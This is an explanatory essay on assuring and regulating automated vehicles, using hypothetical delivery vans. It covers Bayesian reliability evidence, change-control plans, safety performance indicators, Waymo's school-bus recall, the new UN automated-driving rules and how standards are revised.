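Those reasons are sometimes good. Salako and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can act when the original system doesn't. If the vans gained a second emergency brake, they should hit a pedestrian only where the old vans would have too. The belief would be harder to defend about injury crashes as a whole, because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

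The 2026 paper leaves software updates and other changes to the car for later work, but the earlier papers allow for them. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, deals specifically with software that people think is better than its predecessor. For version 4.4, the operator could look up how often past retraining made stopping performance worse. If that happened in 4 of 40 updates, 90% would be a defensible figure, though it would describe retraining in general and not this particular detector.

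### What the method takes for granted

The obvious criticism is that the result depends heavily on the starting beliefs. Salako and colleagues consider a car whose maker is 90% confident beforehand that it causes at most one fatal event in 10 billion miles. After about 75 million miles without a fatal event, the maker could be 95% confident that the rate is at most one in 100 million miles. Someone with no such starting belief would need about 300 million miles. The maker's starting belief cuts the required driving by three quarters, and the maker has an interest in holding it.

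Supporters of the method can reply that an ordinary prior contains at least as many judgements, most of them implicit in the shape of its curve. With this method, a regulator can see each belief and ask for the evidence behind it. Salako and colleagues also warn against trying several forms of belief and keeping the one with the best result, which they call unethical and dangerous. The reply is convincing, but it shows only that the method's numbers are easier to dispute, not that they are correct.

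A more technical criticism is that the calculations treat scenarios as independent, when twenty encounters on the same foggy morning, for example, are not. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) addresses this by applying the same worst-case reasoning to the statistical model, so the assessor can also express doubt about independence. This will probably require a longer test programme.

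### Why the daytime record doesn't cover night

The operator now asks to deliver after sunset. Unlike the change from winter to summer, this one would make people harder to see, and the detector already has trouble with dark coats in daylight. The software, vans and streets would stay the same, and lighter traffic would help, but the authority has no good reason to be 90% confident that the vans would be no more likely to fail at night than in daylight.

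Suppose the authority is only 30% confident. Even if it generously kept its starting confidence in the vans' night performance at 80%, a prior that fits these beliefs gives only about 73% after 1,000 clean daytime scenarios and no night driving. The calculation would guarantee less confidence with the daytime record than without it, because vans that are perfect in daylight and dangerous after dark would be expected to produce a clean daytime record. The authority should leave the record out of this calculation.

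It could use a weaker belief, for example that injury crashes are at most three times as frequent at night. The pilot's daytime upper limit of 2.5 injury crashes per million km would then become 7.5 at night, which is 15 times the permitted rate. Someone would still have to justify the factor of three.

Individual items of evidence may still apply at night even though the crash record doesn't. Darkness doesn't affect the proof about the stop command, and it has little effect on the brakes unless the road is colder or icier. The operator has to repeat the detection tests under street lamps and headlights, with dummies in dark clothing, and check that remote staff notice alarms as quickly at two in the morning as at two in the afternoon. It should also review the hazard list, since the vans will meet more drunk pedestrians and more cyclists without lights.

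A move from night driving to daytime driving would be easier to support. Salako and colleagues say that deliberately difficult testing can justify a belief in improvement, provided the testers are right about which conditions are difficult for the system. An operator that expects to seek permission for night driving could therefore do more of its testing in the dark from the beginning, on a track where the extra difficulty endangers nobody.

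### Proven in use and substantial equivalence

Long before driverless cars, engineers trusted a component in a new application if its operating record showed that it had worked well for long enough elsewhere. They called such a component *proven in use*. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts such a record only for an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because a small change seldom ruins reliability and the old record is still relevant, though slightly less so.

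Others think the whole idea is too generous. On a system safety mailing list, Graydon (2013), in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, described it as an argument by analogy: the software worked in one setting, the new setting is similar, so the software will work there too. Peter Ladkin, whom Leveson (2013) quotes in the same discussion, defended it as "a well-rehearsed statistical argument" that had been accepted for decades.

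The statistics are sound if the old and new conditions match, but concluding that they match is a separate step that relies on analogy. That conclusion can be wrong for reasons that are easy to miss, for instance if the new users switch on a maintenance mode that nobody used before.

Standards bodies also disagree about software statistics more generally. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* contrasts IEC 61508, which recommends probabilistic testing, with the aviation standard DO-178C. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data such as defect counts, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results.

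Martyn, another contributor to the discussion, proposed a safeguard that would suit the vans. After any failure or change, a safety assessor would have to certify whether the safety case is still valid. If it isn't, the owner would have to find other evidence or withdraw the system. The owner would therefore bear the risk of a wrong "proven in use" claim.

Many medical devices rely on *substantial equivalence*, a comparison with an existing product. This approach needs less operating data, but if each new device is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before, the last in a long chain can be much worse than the device regulators originally examined. The same could happen with software updates. If each update is allowed to raise the share of pedestrians missed by 0.2 percentage points, ten updates could raise it by two points without any of them failing its test.

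### Agreeing on updates in advance

FDA has a way to avoid a new review for every update to a medical device that contains AI. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, and if FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, which FDA's August 2025 edition keeps:

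- A **description of modifications** lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data of the same type.
- A **modification protocol** states how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed beforehand, and inform users.
- An **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, to guard against the slow decline described above. If a version fails its tests and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may need a new authorisation, and FDA can take legal action.

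To show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one that has a plan, a manufacturer must compare it with the version that FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. The manufacturer can use an updated version for the comparison only after FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

The guidance doesn't apply to delivery vans, but the transport authority could borrow the idea:

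| Proposed change | In the plan? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the detector on more images from the city | Yes | No group of road users fares worse than under version 4.3 or the latest version, and track runs stay within 25 metres |
| Fitting a newer camera of the same type | Yes | The same tests, plus new calibration checks |
| Driving faster than 50 km/h | No | It changes the role |
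| Delivering at night | No | It changes the role |

A fixed protocol may miss an unexpected effect of an update because people write the tests before they know what the update will do. FDA partly addresses this by recommending, where applicable, tests of the whole device, including functions that the update was not supposed to change. A manufacturer could still miss a problem that none of its specifications cover.

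A company might also keep retraining until a version passes. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten unsafe versions will pass. FDA's recommendation to record unresolved failures helps only if someone reads the records. For the vans, the authority could require the operator to report every version it tested, including those it abandoned, and to use fresh test images after each failure.

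## Monitoring after approval, and when to restrict or withdraw it

The authority approved the ten-van trial because it accepted assumptions, for instance that the software detects people in dark coats at most 0.3 seconds late. Any of these could stop being true once the vans are operating, perhaps because of an update or a new school on a route, so the operator has to keep measuring whether they hold.

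UL 4600 uses the term *safety performance indicator* (SPI) for a measurement of this kind. As Herd and Heinemann explain, each SPI belongs to a claim in the safety case and has a threshold, and a measurement beyond the threshold means that the claim no longer holds. Parcels delivered per hour is a performance figure too, but no safety claim depends on it. *Lagging* indicators, such as crashes, record failures that have already happened. *Leading* indicators, such as near misses, hard braking and departures from the ODD, can give a warning before anyone is hurt. A few entries for the vans might look like this:

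| Assumption | Indicator | Type | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software detects dark coats at most 0.3 seconds late | Delay in a weekly sample of video | Leading | Any delay over 0.3 seconds | Head of detection software |
| Vans slow down where parked vehicles hide the kerb | Speed past parked vehicles | Leading | Too fast to stop in more than 1% of passes | Head of driving software |
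| Remote staff notice alarms in time | Time from alarm to response | Leading | Over 10 seconds for more than 1% of alarms | Control-room manager |
| Vans work only in daytime | Minutes on the road after sunset | Leading | Any | Dispatch manager |
| Injury crashes stay within the permitted rate | Number of injury crashes | Lagging | Two in a month | Safety director |

Each owner should be one person who can take vans off the road without permission from whoever is responsible for delivery times. The indicators also need checking, because a month without alarms may only mean that the alarm log has stopped working. Herd and Heinemann cite work by Ratiu and colleagues that adds "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the indicators can be trusted.

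More indicators also mean more false alarms. If the operator had 20 independent indicators and each had a 1% chance of crossing its threshold by luck in a given month, at least one would cross in about 18% of months. Crossing most thresholds should therefore lead to an investigation before any restriction or withdrawal.

### Why a crash trigger is slow

The full fleet of 50 vans would drive 225,000 km in a 30-day month. At the permitted rate of one injury crash per 2 million km, the expected number of injury crashes is:

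225,000 ÷ 2,000,000 ≈ 0.11

Vans exactly at the limit have about a 0.6% chance of two or more injury crashes in the same month. They would set off this trigger by bad luck about once in 14 years, so it is fair to the operator. The same trigger suits the trial, because ten vans at the weaker limit of 2.5 injury crashes per million km would also average 0.11 a month.

But suppose an update triples the crash rate. The expected number of injury crashes rises to 0.34 a month, and the chance of two or more in a month is still under 5%. The trigger would take about 22 months to fire on average, and by then the vans would have had about seven injury crashes.

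The authority could act after a single crash instead. That would catch the tripled rate in about 29% of months, but vans crashing at the permitted rate would also trigger action in about 11%. The authority could also count crashes over a longer period. A trigger of five injury crashes in a year has only a 1.2% chance of a false alarm and a 38% chance of catching the tripled rate, but people would be exposed to the danger for most of that year. Injury crashes are too rare to reveal a change quickly, whatever the threshold.

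### What leading indicators can predict

Suppose the vans normally brake hard twice in every 1,000 km. The full fleet would then brake hard about 15 times a day, and if the rate tripled, the operator would see about 45 cases on the first day. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, which covers how Britain's planned regulator could monitor automated vehicles in use, recommends combining leading and lagging indicators because crash statistics alone are not enough.

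A leading indicator is useful only if it is related to harm. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that tested how well several indicators distinguished crashes from normal driving. It used SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings from ordinary people's cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. *Distance headway*, the gap to the vehicle ahead, had an area under the curve of 0.883. *Time to collision*, how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction, had 0.832.

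The area under the curve is the probability that a measure will rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. For the headway measure, that probability is 88.3%. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect indicator 100%. Both results are good, but they don't mean that 88.3% of warnings would be correct. If a threshold flagged 80% of dangerous moments and 15% of normal ones, and one moment in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be nearly 1,900 false warnings for every correct one. The operator could still watch for a rise in the total number of warnings, but staff couldn't review each one.

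The recordings are also of human drivers. A van might always keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead but fail to notice pedestrians, and distance headway would not reveal that. Hard braking can also mislead, because it can become less frequent when the software stops detecting people. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) examines hard braking as an indicator of crash risk on stretches of road. That could help the authority choose routes, but it does not show whether a fleet that brakes hard more often also injures more people. The operator should compare its own indicators with its crashes and near misses as they accumulate, and drop any that turn out to be unrelated.

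### Updating confidence while the system runs

An SPI usually either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. Herd and Heinemann propose continuously adjusting confidence in the claim instead, using subjective logic to keep uncertainty separate from belief. They tested the method in a driving simulator, on software that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks.

For each camera frame, a monitor compares the cones the software detected with the cones that were there. If the software misses at least half, the frame counts as a violation. The monitor puts the frames into groups of ten. If a group has no violations, belief that the indicator is satisfied is 0.83, and the remaining 0.17 is uncertainty. If it has three violations, belief is 0.58, disbelief is 0.25 and uncertainty is still 0.17.

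The method then updates confidence in the claim about the detector. It first adds the new evidence to the old, which reduces uncertainty, and then moves some belief to disbelief as a penalty for violations. The penalty deliberately departs from ordinary statistics, because adding ten frames with three violations to the detector's earlier test record would only lower belief from 95.6% to 95.5%, a drop too small to notice.

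In the simulated scenes, confidence fell as soon as the detector missed several cones, probably because something blocked its view, and then recovered slowly. A short night scene left more uncertainty because it contained little evidence. These results show that the calculation works as intended, but not that it would have prevented an accident.

The main obstacle to using the method on the vans is that it needs the position of every cone, which the simulator provides. On a street, the van has no record of the pedestrians it has missed, so the operator would need a second sensor or people to check the video. The threshold also matters because a detector could miss just under half the cones in every frame without a single violation. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although one badly placed lorry could cause missed detections in several groups in a row. Herd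 and Heinemann acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning. They suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time, which would avoid constant switching but would be too slow for a van that has just stopped detecting people.

### What companies have to report

An operator's monitoring is of limited use to the authority if the operator doesn't share the results. The UN texts on automated driving therefore require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN Regulation 185 is not yet binding and that the European Commission has already proposed changes to the regulation's reporting rules.

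In the United States, NHTSA collects crash reports under a standing order. The version that took effect in June 2025 gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag, and lets them report many less serious ones monthly. One of these reports led directly to an investigation in January 2026, recorded in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

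But the order covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a driverless car that breaks a traffic law and happens to hit nobody. A serious problem with school buses fell outside the order for this reason.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses, and the new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then drove on.

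Waymo identified the first known case, which happened on 22 September, through its own monitoring. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that a news report about the Atlanta incident prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency inferred that similar incidents had probably happened before. The recall filing doesn't give the date of Waymo's discovery, so it is unclear whether the company or the journalists noticed first.

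Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next regular update, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. In December, Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, had meanwhile counted 19 violations. Its lawyer complained that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some cars did not receive the updates until 17 November, so those five don't prove that the fix failed. The later cases are stronger evidence. By late January the district had documented 23 violations, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that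 they had continued after the recall.

One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes the incident. Fixing the driving software alone could not have prevented it, which is a good reason to monitor remote workers' answers as well as their response times.

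Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board had also looked at how often people pass school buses illegally. The Waymo cars might not look bad compared with the average driver, but a competent and careful driver would have waited.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked, saying that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation had occurred after the fix was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and is still open. The illegal passing therefore recurred, but nobody has yet established how much of it came from the original fault.

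Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That is encouraging, though schools close in summer, and police can issue a citation only if somebody records the violation. A better indicator would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car drove on too early. Waymo could calculate this from its own logs.

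### Are the public test subjects?

Eriksson criticises European approval for making the public subjects in an open-ended experiment, and this criticism is partly about monitoring. A vehicle's behaviour emerges from its interactions with an open environment, so nobody can fully inspect it in a laboratory. The EU therefore keeps adjusting both the technology and the rules after the vehicles are on sale, which Eriksson thinks removes the boundary between testing and deployment.

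Supporters of monitoring can reply that some risks show up only in use, because even a very good test programme will miss combinations of circumstances that nobody imagined. Refusing every system with such risks would also mean refusing some that would injure fewer people than human drivers do.

The school bus case, although American, partly supports each side. The fault came from an interaction between two features, and Waymo found its cause by analysing events on the road. But a stopped school bus is a foreseeable situation, and a test with a bus stopped for a minute might well have shown that the new software would drive on. The reply therefore justifies monitoring for surprises, but not leaving out tests for known dangers.

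Eriksson's criticism is also persuasive when monitoring has no clear consequence. The vans' trial is easier to defend because it ends after 180 days and the authority set the conditions for stopping it beforehand. The authority should publish those conditions and the monthly results so that people on the streets can at least find out what risk they are taking, even though they still haven't consented to it.

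### Investigating, restricting, suspending and withdrawing

An indicator beyond its threshold shouldn't always stop the whole fleet. The authority can match its response to the danger:

| Response | When the authority would use it for the vans | What would restore full permission |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | One injury crash, or a leading indicator beyond its threshold | An explanation that the authority has checked against the logs |
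| Restrict | A danger confined to certain streets, hours or speeds | A fix that passes new tests in those conditions |
| Suspend | Two injury crashes in a month, or one event that reveals a serious danger nobody can yet explain | A known cause, an independently tested fix and a gradual return |
| Withdraw | Evidence that the claim is false and the operator can't correct it, or deliberate concealment | A new application |

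The authority doesn't have to finish investigating before it restricts the vans. In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). Four days later, an NHTSA official asked by email whether Waymo had stopped or planned to (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined the district's request because it considered the software fix sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

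The district's request was reasonable. Agreeing to it would have cost Waymo some fares while investigators checked the fix, whereas operating with a fix that didn't work could have killed a child. The transport authority should write the power to impose such limits into the vans' permit, so that it doesn't need the operator's agreement.

If an update caused the problem, going back to the previous version may be the quickest restriction, provided that the evidence for that version still applies. Suspension is better if nobody knows the cause or if the operator has stopped supplying data. The authority should also suspend the vans if it suspects that a report is false, as California did with Cruise, because every other decision about the fleet depends on the operator's reports.

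Lifting a restriction takes evidence that the fix works, and people tend to ask for too little. Suppose the vans drove on too early in 2% of their encounters with stopped school buses. After the fix, 150 independent encounters without a failure would give 95% confidence only that the rate is below 2%, which would barely show an improvement. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the operator would need 1,500 encounters without a failure. The operator could simulate most of these, if the simulator qualifies for that use, and run the rest on a track and then on streets with an attendant in the van.

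A suspended fleet can't collect ordinary driving evidence, and a lack of incidents while the vans are parked doesn't show that they are safe. When the authority suspends the vans, it should state what evidence it will need to let them return, before the operator has results to argue from. It could then let two vans return with attendants, check their logs every day, and add more vans only if the indicator that revealed the problem stays within its threshold.

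## Revising the standard

Revising the standard changes the rules on what evidence counts for all applicants, whereas requalification checks whether one system still deserves its approval under the existing rules.

The vans have trouble detecting people in dark coats, so the operator has to improve its detector and repeat the track runs. The authority should also change its rule about dummies, because the dummy is easier to detect than some people, and another operator could pass the same test with the same weakness.

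### When a revision is due

After an incident, it helps to check whether a system could meet every requirement in the standard and still have the fault. If it could, the standard should be revised. If the company broke a rule, the regulator needs to enforce it. Cruise broke a rule by filing incomplete crash reports. Waymo's school bus problem also exposed a gap in the rules, because it fell outside the American reporting order.

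A standard may need revision before anything goes wrong if new technology eliminates or greatly weakens the evidence it requires. Better methods can also justify a revision. If someone found an inexpensive way to expose rare simulator errors, an authority that still asked only for 30 paired braking runs would be accepting weaker evidence than it needed to. The strongest reason for revision is that approved systems turn out to be more dangerous than predicted in their files, but regulators can discover this only if they look for it.

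### The UN rules and their second phase

Twelve parties, counting the EU as one, supported Global Technical Regulation 26 in June 2026, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UN Regulation 185, by contrast, is adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, under the United Nations notice of 30 July. It takes effect on the day it is adopted, though a country can accept the regulation but choose not to apply it from that date. The secretary of the UN working party behind the rules expects them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

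The new group drafting the next version is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's mandate includes at least two rounds of amendments, with drafts due by January 2028 and January 2029. Regulation 185 is expected to take effect about a year after its January 2026 draft. At that pace, the second round would take effect in early 2030.

Part of revising the standard is fixing faults in the existing text. In October, Britain reported that the assessment clauses in section 8 of Regulation 185 don't match the requirements in sections 6 and 7, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Some requirements have no assessment clause, so each authority has to devise its own check. Since countries recognise one another's approvals, the most lenient check could become the effective standard for all of them. Some assessment clauses have no matching requirement,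 so an authority could fail a manufacturer for not doing something the regulation never required. Britain asked whether to align section 8 with the other sections, simplify it, merge it into them, remove it or leave it alone.

A longer British list of problems includes an undefined "area of operation" and a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", the term for events that manufacturers have to report. Two reporting templates also divide the vehicle into different damage areas, which would make it harder to pool crash data. The Global Technical Regulation has some wrong cross-references, which GlobalAutoRegs lists with their corrections. The first digit of each wrong number is two too high, so the drafters probably copied the numbers from Regulation 185, which numbers its sections differently. These mistakes are easy to fix, but until then they will send assessors to the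 wrong paragraph.

The European Commission's October overview lists subjects that the first version left out or that need more thought, including "safety case suitability testing and evidence generation". The UN has built its rules around the safety case, but harder questions about how to test one remain open.

Definitions are also under review. In May, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some experts wondered whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. The draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a vehicle may encounter, and the experts agreed to discuss the proposal further. If they accept it, manufacturers may need evidence about dogs and deer beyond what they need to support a claim about injuries to people.

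### Driving systems built as one network

Japan is leading the work on *end-to-end* systems, in which one AI model handles the whole driving task. In its October paper, Japan names some advantages, such as less dependence on detailed maps, and raises concerns that people can't easily see how the model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of a crash. Japan proposed to identify the issues first, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then draft amendments.

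Governments and manufacturers have since replied, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, they broadly agree that Regulation 185 already suits end-to-end systems and that the rules should not treat them as a special case. Japan now wants to move to the second step, which could lead to amendments or just to new guidance.

That view is reasonable for tests of the whole vehicle, since a test house can measure where a van stops without knowing how its software is organised. But much of the vans' file depends on a separate pedestrian detector. When the vans reacted late to people in dark coats, engineers could measure the detector's delay and retrain it. With a single end-to-end network, they might be unable to tell whether the van detected the person late or detected her in time and braked late. The effects of an update would also be harder to trace. A technology-neutral rule can still require every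 manufacturer, for example, to explain a failure well enough to show that its fix addresses the cause. That requirement may be much harder to meet with an end-to-end system.

In an October presentation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands suggested a different approach to AI in vehicles, which is to audit how a company manages its data, models and changes. This would avoid the need for product-specific AI test procedures and for a new approval each time a model is updated. It would save a lot of work, but an audit gives evidence about the company's process and can't show that the latest model stops for pedestrians.

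### Guidance that changes faster than law

A separate interpretation document explains the UN rules and gives examples of acceptable evidence. At one meeting in July, experts dealt with nearly 60 requests to change it. The revised text went to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum in November for possible adoption in March 2027, according to UNECE. Guidance isn't subject to the six-month objection period, so experts can correct a bad example long before they could amend the regulation. Some countries wanted the document finished sooner, while others objected that changing the timetable could disrupt their national consultations.

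Guidance risks adding duties that no government voted for. The May draft states that it introduces no new obligations, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that it also contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. A proposal published by UNECE would add that the examples are not compulsory and that each safety case must be judged on its merits. Even so, assessors who are short of time may use the examples as a checklist, and manufacturers with a launch date to meet may find it easier to comply than to argue.

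One such duty was nearly adopted. The draft expected companies to maintain their safety managers' competence through structured training, but a July proposal deleted this and referred only to the existence of training plans. Guidance can narrow a duty just as quietly. In another July text, drafters removed wording about where a vehicle selects to stop after a problem, and postponed the question of what to do when that place contributes to a collision. If a van stopped just beyond a blind bend and a car ran into it, the guidance could affect whether the authority learned that the stopping place was to blame.

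The working party published its substantive changes separately from the editorial ones, which makes substantive additions easier to spot. It could also require every sentence of guidance to cite the clause it explains. Any sentence that couldn't cite one would have to go through the slower legal process.

Guidance can also become outdated when the law changes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) records a proposal to update the interpretation document for the UN's software-update regulation because the regulation had changed.

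### Revisions in Europe, America and Britain

The EU amended its regulation on automated driving in March 2026. Until then, a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year under the small-series scheme. The amendment is a step toward lifting that limit, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The EU had planned to have rules for unlimited production of fully automated vehicles by July 2024.

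Earlier European Commission slides describe a sensible sequence of approving small series, collecting evidence of how the vehicles perform, and then moving to unlimited numbers. But the Commission's stated reasons for the amendment are progress in technology and new UN rules on steering and braking, and it gives no operating results from the small series.

Another weakness of the new parking tests is that the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in them, which is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that can't detect a crawling child might therefore be tested with something larger. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can ask for more tests, so it should check the manufacturer's choice of object first.

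In the United States, NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* begins the first revision of the agency's guidance since 2017. NHTSA will publish draft chapters as they are ready, take comments until July 2027 or later, and then combine the chapters. Publishing by chapter gets advice out sooner, but a chapter on safety cases could appear before the one on testing and use terms that no longer fit once the testing chapter is out. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the government is also spending $5 million over three years on a first national performance standard, with a consortium linked to SAE.

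Britain is writing its safety principles for self-driving vehicles before its full regulatory system starts. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on a draft Statement of Safety Principles, explains that officials will use the principles to decide whether a self-driving vehicle may use public roads. The draft contains ten principles, and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister responsible, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament that an earlier call for evidence had covered how the principles could be measured. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the industry association ITS UK, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and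 practical evidence requirements. Without these, two assessors could apply the same principle to the same van and reach different conclusions about whether it anticipates hazards.

UL 4600 can change faster because it is a voluntary standard, so no legislature has to approve revisions. The first edition came out in 2020, the second in 2022, and the third, which added material on trucks, in 2023. The American system for approving such standards requires a review at least every five years. An authority that refers to UL 4600 in a permit should name the edition. If it writes "the latest edition", a committee it doesn't control can change the operator's duties by publishing a new one.

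### Old approvals and new rules

A revised standard can take years to come into force. UN experts agreed in November that testing emergency braking for pedestrians at night is a priority. The new version would take effect in September 2028, with a transition of two to three years. Manufacturers need some of that time to redesign sensors and book test tracks, but pedestrians meanwhile remain exposed to the older systems.

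During a transition, old and new approvals are both valid. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *GB Type Approval Scheme*, Britain accepts UN approvals without reassessing them as long as they meet the minimum version set by the transition rules. A vehicle can therefore have a valid approval under a version that experts have already decided to replace.

The authority also has to decide which vehicles the new rule covers. Suppose it adds a test with a dummy in a dark coat:

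| Who must pass | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New applicants only | Nobody has to reopen an old file | Vans already on the road keep the weakness |
| Every van added to a fleet | The weakness disappears as operators replace vans | Similar vans may run under different rules for years |
| Every van in service | Pedestrians get the same protection from all vans | Operators must pay for tests they could not have planned for |

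Exempting old approvals makes sense when a revision changes only how people write or file their evidence. It is much harder to justify when the revision responds to a known danger, especially one that a software update could remove. For the dark-coat test, the authority could give existing operators six months to pass and limit their vans to 40 km/h until they do.

The applicant usually pays for new evidence. If new track tests cost €200,000, they would add €4,000 per van for a fleet of 50 but only about €133 per vehicle for a manufacturer selling 1,500. Expensive revisions therefore favour large companies even when the same rule applies to everyone. British officials have raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that one assessment could serve several models. But they warn that a supplier might withhold information from the vehicle manufacturer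 and that legal responsibility could become unclear. An authority could instead pay for shared evidence, such as a well-tested dummy that every operator may use.

### Stability against currency

A standard shouldn't change too often. The full fleet of vans needs 800 days to drive 6 million km, so if the authority redefined "injury crash" every two years, the operator could never finish collecting its evidence under one definition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has urged similar caution about crash recorders, arguing that new technical capabilities alone don't justify new requirements.

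But waiting to revise a standard also has risks, especially for AI agents, whose Remote Labor Index scores rose so fast that year-old results were misleading. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework. That is the right way to treat them, because no system has yet been approved under them.

The best compromise is probably to revise different parts of the standard at different speeds. Crash definitions and acceptance criteria should stay the same for years, so that records remain comparable. Test methods can change as soon as someone shows that a new one finds faults the old one misses. When a definition has to change, operators should report under both the old and new versions for a while.

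### Checking a standard against its own record

A regulator can test its standard by comparing the risk that files predicted at approval with the risk that followed. Suppose ten cities use the same standard, and each approves a fleet whose file predicts 0.3 injury crashes per million km. After each fleet has driven 5 million km, the cities should have seen about 15 injury crashes in total:

10 × 5 million km × 0.3 per million km = 15

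Suppose the cities' fleets had 27 crashes in total. If the predictions were right, a total that high would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The combined rate would be 0.54 per million km, above the permitted 0.5. This would have been hard for any one city to discover alone, because a fleet with 1.5 expected crashes has about a 19% chance of having three or more through bad luck.

The total shows that something is wrong with the predictions but not what, so the files also need smaller predictions, such as how often people step out from between parked vehicles and how quickly the software detects them. If the software detected people as quickly as predicted but they stepped out twice as often, the exposure data was wrong and the track tests may be fine. These events are also common enough that reviewers can check the predictions within months.

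The comparison also requires a best estimate in each file, because an acceptance criterion is a limit rather than a prediction. Operators update their software, so crashes have to be matched to the versions that the reviewers assessed. Refused systems leave no operating record, so the method can reveal a standard that is too lenient but provides little evidence of one that is too strict. A refused system that operates safely in another city would be a useful sign that the standard is too strict.

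No road regulator is known to publish this comparison systematically for automated vehicles. Waymo checks its own predictions against later crashes, but that tests only one company's methods. NHTSA doesn't approve vehicle models before sale, so it usually has no pre-sale prediction of its own to check. Britain may come closest. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) summarises plans to evaluate fleets every year against the same principles that guide their authorisation. These evaluations would judge the fleets, but officials could also use the results to judge the principles. The European Commission has proposed that the UN rules explicitly link monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval, but this is still only a candidate for the second phase.

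Any such check depends on crashes being reported consistently over time. NHTSA is seeking to renew its crash-reporting requirements for three years, while reducing the burden on companies and focusing on safety-critical information. That may be sensible, but if the new requirements leave out minor crashes, the reported total could fall even if the vehicles are no safer. The authority approving the van trial can avoid some of these problems by recording its predictions and definitions on the day it approves the trial, then publishing them beside the results 180 days later.
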